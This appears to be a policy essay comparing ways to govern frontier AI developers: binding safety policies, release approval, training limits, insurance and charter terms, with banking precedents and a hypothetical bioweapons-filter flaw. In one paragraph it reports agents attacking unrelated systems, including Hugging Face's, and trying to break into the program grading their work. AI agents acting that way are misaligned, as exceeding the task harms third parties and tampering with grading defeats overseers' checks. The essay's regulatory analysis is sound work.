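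Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A company's lead is a good reason to distrust its proposals to limit how fast others may go, but it matters less for a rule that makes every board hear from its company's evaluators, since the leader would have to obey that rule too.

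### Safety policies that bind

California already requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The main ways to strengthen this requirement would be higher penalties and a federal version. It could affect directors more than the $1 million maximum fine suggests, because Delaware judges treat a director's decision to let the company break positive law as bad faith. SolarWinds' directors escaped liability partly because the guidance they had neglected was not law. An AI developer's directors would lose that defense if the company were legally bound to follow its safety policy.

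The weakness is that companies write the policies themselves. A company that can be punished for breaking its policy has a reason to promise less, and it can also change the policy. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for AI-automated research among the changes since the previous report. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons, because methods for measuring AI improve quickly, but a limit that a company can change whenever it gets close does little to restrain it.

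Legislators could respond by setting minimum contents and delaying changes. For example, they might require 60 days' public notice before a developer weakens a safeguard, and forbid the change if it concerns a weakness that evaluators have already reported. Regulators would also have to avoid punishing companies for what they disclose. Australia's supervisor penalized three banks for weaknesses they had disclosed, and a developer that expected the same treatment would describe its problems more vaguely.

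Evidence from banking strongly supports this lever when the policy is specific. Most of the FDIC's claims against directors are based on transactions that broke the bank's own rules. A loan above a fixed limit is easy to prove, but a promise to keep risk "low" is much harder to enforce. TransUnion's directors won because the company had a reasonable argument about what a binding order meant, and directors would often have a similar one about a vague safety policy.

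### Approval before release

Most of the other levers depend on somebody stopping a dangerous release. If developers needed approval first, no release would happen until an official agreed to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate committee in May 2023 an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability. The federal testing framework of June 2026 is officially voluntary, but in practice it comes close to requiring approval.

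Critics of licensing doubt that an agency could judge models well or quickly. If an official had a model for as little time as METR had Mythos 5.1, the decision would rest largely on the developer's own test results. A slow agency would delay useful products, and an agency answerable to politicians might favor a company those politicians liked. The government could reduce these problems by publishing the tests in advance and letting a release go ahead after a fixed period unless the agency gave written reasons for blocking it. So far, however, it has refused to release information about its framework.

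Banks generally don't need permission for each new loan product, but they do need it for mergers, so a bank with a pending merger has a strong reason to satisfy its examiner. Wells Fargo and four other banks fixed their living wills when regulators set deadlines and penalties in advance. These cases suggest that a company will work hard for an approval it needs, but not that an agency could recognize a dangerous model within 30 days.

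Approval also comes late in a model's development. Amodei's main example of danger is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face's, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. A rule about releases would not have applied because the agents were still being tested.

### Limits until repairs are finished

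A limit on training or internal use would cover that earlier stage. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that Amodei proposes a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally. A government could also copy the asset cap and bar a developer from training a larger model, or from letting its agents work unsupervised, until an outside reviewer confirms that it has fixed a particular weakness.

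It would be hard to choose what to limit. A cap on computing power alone, which seems the natural equivalent of a cap on the assets on a bank's balance sheet, could have left most of Anthropic's acceleration untouched. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. A limit on particular uses, such as letting AI agents change training code without human approval, would address the danger more directly but be much harder to check from outside.

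Many opponents also fear that limits would help China or careless competitors. Amodei argues that coordinated limits would let developers keep their commercial position and the United States keep its lead. But he accepts that some coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support, since competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. A limit tied to one company's unfixed weakness avoids the antitrust problem, because the government imposes it and no other company has to agree.

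Wells Fargo's asset cap got its leaders' attention at once but lasted more than seven years, partly because the bank could not produce an acceptable plan. Commonwealth Bank, which had a smaller penalty but a list of repairs from the start, finished in about half the time. For AI, a list of required repairs would matter even more than the size of the penalty. A developer that does not know which test it must pass to have a limit lifted can only guess what to fix, and by the time it finds out, it may be training a different model.

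### Compulsory insurance

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes requiring the few frontier AI developers to carry liability insurance for a narrow set of catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with chemical or biological weapons. The insurer would have to pay for a disaster, so it would have a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for poor controls. The requirement would have to exclude captive insurers, which are owned by the companies they insure. Otherwise the largest developers would use captives, and a captive would rarely refuse its owner coverage.

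Insurers may not want to sell such policies. If they don't, requiring developers to buy them would amount to a ban on AI development, which the same paper calls a "pyrrhic victory". The proposed solution is for developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear power companies did with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Each member would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to want them to be careful.

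The nuclear comparison has limits. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of shutdowns, and a separate federal scheme covers harm to the public. An AI mutual would mostly pay for harm to outsiders, so its members would bear less of the loss unless the law made them liable for it. American power companies also seldom competed directly for customers, while AI developers might not let rivals inspect their training methods.

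Private insurance also would not fully cover the worst catastrophes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy (2026)* estimates that private insurers could cover losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with strain, but could hardly insure anything larger. If a developer had $20 billion of cover and its model caused $100 billion of damage, victims would have to recover the other $80 billion from the developer, or the public would bear it.

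Directors' liability insurers have rarely tried to improve boards, but many cyber insurers demanded specific controls once ransomware claims rose. An insurer covering AI catastrophes would have almost no past claims to learn from. It might start with controls that are easy to check, such as whether the safety filters run on all of a model's traffic. It would probably have less influence on how directors use what they learn.

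### Charter terms and promises to state officials

A company can give its safety committee lasting powers by writing them into its charter or promising them to an official who can go to court. OpenAI made such a promise when it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its committee could halt releases. A stronger version would put the power to halt releases in every developer's charter, let the committee appoint its own evaluators, and require an outside body's consent before the company could weaken either provision.

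The two attorneys general could ask for so much because OpenAI began as a charity. They have no similar hold over Google, Meta or SpaceX, whose controlling shareholders could refuse such terms. But the FTC got Meta to create an independent privacy committee as part of a settlement. An agency that catches a developer breaking the law could ask for a safety committee in the same way, though usually only after something had gone wrong.

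A charter term also works only if someone enforces it. In October 2026, Anthropic's trust had the power to choose a majority of the board but had not yet done so, because it had left one of its seats empty. OpenAI's promise to separate the Foundation's board from the company's had a deadline and two officials monitoring it, which may help explain why Christiano was appointed before the deadline.

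Commonwealth Bank's enforceable undertaking is the best precedent because it combined a list of specific repairs with a supervisor who could go to court to enforce them. This approach should carry over fairly well to frontier AI, since it does not depend on deposit insurance or a mature set of standards. But the supervisor would need enough technical staff to tell when a company has breached its undertaking.

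### A weakness found a month before release

Suppose a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue plans to release a model on June 1. On May 1, an outside evaluator tells the board's independent committee that the model's filter against biological weapons fails when a user splits a request among several AI agents. Managers have known this since February. Fixing the filter will take about ten weeks, so doing it before release would mean a six-week delay, which would cost $300 million at $50 million a week.

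Suppose that releasing the model unrepaired carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing outsiders $50 billion. Their expected loss is $500 million, so the delay is worth it for society. If courts would make the company pay a fifth of the damage, its own expected loss is only $100 million, and a board that thought only about money would release the model on time.

| | Accord alone | Enforceable safety policy | Approval before release |
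|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the June 1 release? | The full board, or the committee if the board gave it that power | The same directors, who now face a breach of law | The agency, by withholding consent |
| What does the company expect to lose by releasing unrepaired? | $100 million | $100 million plus the expected fine | It cannot lawfully release |
| What does it lose by waiting? | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million, plus $50 million for each extra week of review |

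Under the Accord alone, the committee has met its first duty by receiving the report. It is also supposed to ensure that the company fixes the weakness, but it has no deadline and no stated power over the release. The chief executive proposes to launch on time, watch for misuse and repair the filter by July. The committee can object and take the matter to the full board. If the board discusses the report and accepts the chief executive's plan, the business judgment rule will probably protect the directors, because no law forbids the release. At a company whose founder controls the votes, the directors know they could lose their seats by refusing. The evaluator might tell the public if its contract allows that.

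Now suppose the company's published policy rules out any release while a serious weakness in its biological safeguards remains open, and the law makes that policy binding. The fine under a law like California's is $1 million, less than the company would lose from four hours of delay at $50 million a week. But the company's lawyers would have to tell the committee that the release would be illegal, and the evaluator's report would prove that the directors knew about the weakness. If shareholders later sued, exculpation would not protect the directors, and the company could not reimburse them for a settlement. That would probably worry them far more than the fine. A fine of 3 percent of revenue, or $1.2 billion, would also make waiting cheaper for the company if the board thought the chance of being fined was above one in six.

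The company could still try to change the policy. California gives developers 30 days to publish a material change and justify it. If managers weakened the rule on May 20, they could release the model on June 1 and publish the change as late as June 19. The directors would have to approve or allow the change knowing about the evaluator's report, so a court might still find bad faith. Requiring notice before the change took effect would more reliably stop the company from releasing the model under an undisclosed rule. At a Texas company whose shareholders need a 3 percent stake to sue, directors would have less to fear from the courts, so the size of the public fine would matter more.

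If the company needs the agency's approval, the agency also receives the evaluator's report and withholds approval. The directors no longer have to overrule the chief executive, whose company loses $50 million for every week the repair takes and who therefore has the strongest reason to hurry. If the agency needs four weeks to check the repair, the delay costs another $200 million. The company would lose a similar amount if the evaluator was wrong and the agency was slow to realize it. Managers might therefore prefer evaluators who find little, so the committee, rather than management, should choose them.

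Withholding approval for the release would not stop the company from using the model internally. Its staff, and perhaps thousands of its AI agents, have been using the model since before May. Unless the law also limits internal use, only the committee's directors can decide whether that use continues while the filter is broken.
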